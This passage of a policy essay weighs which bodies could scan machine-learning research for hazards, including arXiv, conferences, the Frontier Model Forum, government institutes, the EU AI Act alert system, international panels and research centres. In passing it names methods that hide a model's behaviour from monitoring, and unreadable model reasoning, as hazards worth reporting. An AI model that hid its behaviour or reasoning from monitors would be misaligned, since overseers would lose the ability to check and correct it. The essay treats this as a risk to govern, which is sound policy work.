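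Timing is a bigger problem than workload. The main ethics review in 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, about two months after the submission deadline, and many authors post their papers on arXiv well before a conference decides whether to accept them. NeurIPS also keeps its flags private, so an outside scanner can't learn from them. An ethics review can be published only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish the review. One study of resubmitted papers found that the next conference may never learn of a concern raised at the previous one.

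Conferences are better placed to act on warnings about hazardous research than to identify the hazards themselves. Researchers badly want their papers accepted, so they have a strong reason to comply if a programme committee asks them to remove a dataset or delay releasing code. A horizon scanner could send the ethics chairs a short list of sensitive topics before each review period. The chairs could then ask suitable specialists to look for those topics in submissions, rather than rely on each paper's reviewers to notice them.

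### Companies and the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies know about their own research first, employ many of the best specialists, have plenty of money and can stop a project the same day. But each would be judging work it hopes to profit from, and few outsiders would trust a company that called only its competitors' research hazardous.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Under this agreement, a warning from one company could reach its rivals in days. The agreement doesn't oblige the Forum to warn the public, and it gives the Forum no role in judging the tens of thousands of papers that outsiders write.

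The Forum could usefully receive warnings on its members' behalf. An independent scanner who found a worrying research direction could ask the Forum whether any member had already taken it further in private, and the members could answer without revealing which of them had. An admission would be very informative, though a denial would be weak evidence because the companies have a stake in the answer.

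### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests advanced models and does its own research on their risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tests models and is the US government's main contact for companies that want to collaborate on testing. Both get access to models largely through voluntary agreements, and neither has the power to block a research project or a model.

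Government AI institutes have much of what an assessor needs. Their staff can run experiments to check whether a method works, and companies already trust them with some unreleased models. They can also consult intelligence agencies, which the mousepox team could not do. Researchers at the UK institute were among those who warned in 2025 about unreadable reasoning in AI models.

However, governments can change an institute's purpose quickly. In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one said it would focus more on crime and national security, and the American one on standards, innovation and security. A body that emphasised national security might overlook gradual harm to society, or decide to keep a hazardous method secret and use it. Researchers in rival countries might also suspect that a warning was meant to slow them down.

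### The EU's alert system

The EU AI Act contains the clearest official route from an expert's concern to the use of legal powers. It works as follows:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the law's criteria for a model with systemic risk.
2. The panel sends a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
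3. The Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model.
4. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer when the panel's work requires it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

The alert system is an excellent design for flagging risky models, but it isn't suited to flagging hazardous research. An alert must concern a model, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The panel could have sent an alert about a widely used system that incorporated a hazardous method, but not about the preprint that introduced the method. In the sound-location story, the panel might never have been able to send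 an alert, because a small free program that locates voices probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model.

Lawmakers could extend the system by letting the panel send a milder "research notice". The AI Office would have to reply within, say, 30 days but would gain no new power over authors. The notice would create an official record that someone had raised the issue. However, European officials would then be commenting on research from all over the world, which other governments might resent.

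### International panels

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises existing evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Shorter updates between the annual editions show that its writers can react faster when needed.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. No more than two members can share a nationality, which helps its claim to speak for the whole world. The panel produces an annual summary of the evidence, doesn't tell governments what to do, and leaves out military uses.

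Both groups would be too slow to scan, and negotiating wording among people from many countries is a poor way to describe a weak signal that may turn out to be nothing. They could instead review the scanner's methods once a year and check whether it was ignoring hazards that matter mainly in poorer countries. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research in biology, so relying on national bodies alone would leave out most of the world.

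### Independent research centres

University centres and non-profits can start scanning without a new law. CSET already has the data and software to map research, CSER has experience with expert scans, and Epoch AI follows trends in computing and capabilities. They can also publicly criticise a powerful company without a minister's approval.

Centres can't make anyone act, though, and they see little unpublished work. Most also depend on grants that last a few years, but nobody can fairly judge a ten-year warning until ten years have passed. Many grants for work on AI risk come from a small number of donors, some of whom made their money in technology. A centre would need a long commitment from several funders before it could credibly take responsibility for horizon scanning.

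### How the candidates compare

The grades below are rough judgements of how well each candidate could scan machine-learning research today, not of how well it does its present job.

| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Authority | Money | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Good | Poor on hazards | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Conferences | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
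| Companies and their Forum | Good for their own work | Good | Poor | Good | Good for their own work | Good | Poor |
| Government institutes | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| EU scientific panel | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor over research | Good | Fair |
| International panels | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Research centres | Poor beyond public papers | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |

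Every candidate is rated "poor" on at least one criterion, and some of these weaknesses would be hard to fix. A company can't be independent when it judges its own research, for example. A research centre's lack of money is easier to fix, because a handful of funders could sign a ten-year agreement to support it.

### What an adviser without powers can do

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, shows how much a body can achieve by advice alone. The government set it up in 2005 to advise on the oversight of dual-use biology. It could recommend that a journal remove details, but it couldn't order anyone to.

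According to Morse, the board developed a definition of dual-use research of concern and seven categories of experiment likely to be worrying. This was its most lasting success, since the categories are very close to those in the US policy of July 2026, two decades after the board began. A horizon-scanning group in machine learning could have a similar influence if it wrote the first clear definition of a hazardous research direction, which conferences, funders and companies could all adopt.

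The board was much less effective when it depended on others to act. Officials left its 2007 proposal unanswered for years, and no agency would help carry out its first recommendation on bird flu. An advisory horizon-scanning body should therefore insist from the start on a deadline for replies and a named person responsible for sending them.

The oversight system that grew out of the board's work was also weak because it applied mainly to research funded by the US government. Morse points out that government money now accounts for less than half of life-science funding. The laboratory construction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, fell outside the rules because a pharmaceutical company funded it. Musunuri and colleagues reported in 2021 that Canada required every institution working with pathogens and toxins to assess dual-use risks, whoever was paying. Machine learning needs something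 closer to the Canadian approach because companies pay for so much of its most advanced research.

### The research that nobody posts

Even a perfect scan of arXiv would miss research that companies don't publish. A company might discover a cheaper way to train models, use it in a product and never describe it. Outsiders would see only that the product had improved.

AI systems now do a growing part of this private research. This could weaken one of the best sources of warnings, the specialists close to the work. If a few people supervise hundreds of agents, fewer human specialists will look closely at each result, and a strange result might go into a log that nobody reads. A research direction could also develop within weeks, leaving even a well-informed outsider little lead time.

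Governments could require companies to report, as a California law that took effect in January 2026 already does in part. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models, normally every three months. They must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects some employees who raise concerns. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

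These duties mostly concern models and incidents, so a company could comply fully without mentioning a hazardous method that hadn't yet caused harm. A duty to report research would need a trigger that lawyers can apply. The trigger could be a short list of results, such as a method that more than halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability, or one that reliably hides a model's behaviour from monitoring. Any such list would be incomplete, and companies would argue about the meaning of terms such as "reliably".

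A company could briefly report what a private result makes possible and what still prevents wider use, as a triage pipeline might for public papers, without explaining how the method works. If a company had developed the hearing-aid method in the sound-location story, it could have reported only that it could separate speech from background noise in a ten-second clip. An assessor who knew about the birdsong collection might have seen the connection. But even a brief description would sometimes reveal a valuable idea, so companies would want strict limits on who could read it.

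Confidential sharing works best when the people who collect reports can't punish those who send them. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces the rules, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI version could accept reports from individual researchers as well as from companies, which would make it harder for a company to hide something by not reporting it.

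Smith and Sandbrink worry that researchers with fabricated or badly documented data could invent security concerns to avoid sharing it, and a company could likewise call an embarrassing result too sensitive to disclose. To check such claims, a few assessors would need the right to visit, look at records and question staff. Companies could also run the scanner's software on their agents' research logs and report only the number and type of flags, though an assessor would need to confirm that they had included all the logs.

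### One owner or a division of labour?

A single owner would act faster and be easier to hold to account. Two filters with correlated errors might flag about 520 arXiv papers a month, which four people could read if each paper took an hour. Three engineers could run the software, four specialists could investigate the most serious flags, and two people could deal with authors and officials. With these 13 staff, the owner could read newly flagged papers every day and decide what to do every week. The same people would see what happened to their earlier warnings, which would give them a good chance to learn from their mistakes.

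The alternative is for one body to scan, another to assess and others to act. A research centre could use about nine staff to run the software, do the first reading and report every month. Around 30 part-time specialists, with a small office in a government institute, could assess the reported directions every quarter. They would pass confirmed warnings to whoever had the power to respond, such as a conference, a company, a funder or the AI Office. Each would need a named contact rather than a new department.

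Dividing the work has two main drawbacks. If one good warning in ten is lost at each handoff, only 81% reach someone who can act after two handoffs (0.9 × 0.9). Waiting for each handoff also leaves less time to act. The hearing-aid paper appeared at month 15, and it could have waited up to a month for the next report and up to three more for the specialists' meeting. At worst, the warning would have arrived at month 19, only three months before the free program. A single owner might have called the authors within two weeks.

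Both drawbacks can be reduced. Three specialists could remain on call to assess urgent flags within 48 hours. Every recipient of a warning could have 30 days to reply in writing, even if only to disagree. The scanning body should remain responsible for each warning until the recipient replies, because otherwise everyone involved can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

With those additions, dividing the work seems better than having a single owner. The assessors can reject the scanner's weak flags without defending their own earlier judgement, and companies may share secrets more readily with an assessor that can't punish them. Each candidate would also do work it is already good at. The case for a single owner would become stronger if hazardous directions began to develop too fast for even a 48-hour handover.

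### Censorship and capture

Any organization that labels research hazardous will attract accusations of censorship, some of them fair. Sever says that during the pandemic, people accused bioRxiv and medRxiv of gross irresponsibility for posting COVID-19 papers and of censorship for declining any. An eminent biologist called the staff "wimps" for declining papers that predicted treatments that might have had dangerous side effects.

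The servers eventually stopped posting predictions of COVID-19 treatments based on computation alone. Sever considers this the fairest option, and a clear rule limits favouritism. But a broad rule excludes careful work along with careless work. An equivalent rule in machine learning, such as "no papers on defeating safeguards", would mainly affect safety researchers.

A scanner that cannot block papers is much less able to censor. It can still do damage informally if a nervous funder or employer treats each flag as a final judgment. This is another reason to keep early flags private and let authors reply before anyone else acts on them.

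Capture is harder to notice than censorship because it mostly consists of warnings that nobody gives. If a company paid for the scanner, staff who hoped to work there later or who needed its data might find its research less alarming, even if the company forbade nothing. A government could steer the scanner towards foreign laboratories. Researchers with strong views about one kind of risk could also fill most of the posts and overlook other risks, probably with good intentions.

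Fixed terms for assessors and a limit on how much of the budget can come from any one company or government would help keep the scanner independent. The scanner could also publish a breakdown of its flags by company, university and country. Outside reviewers could score a sample of similar research from sponsors and non-sponsors, with the names removed. If the scanner flagged sponsors' work much less often than the reviewers did, that would suggest its funding was influencing its judgments.
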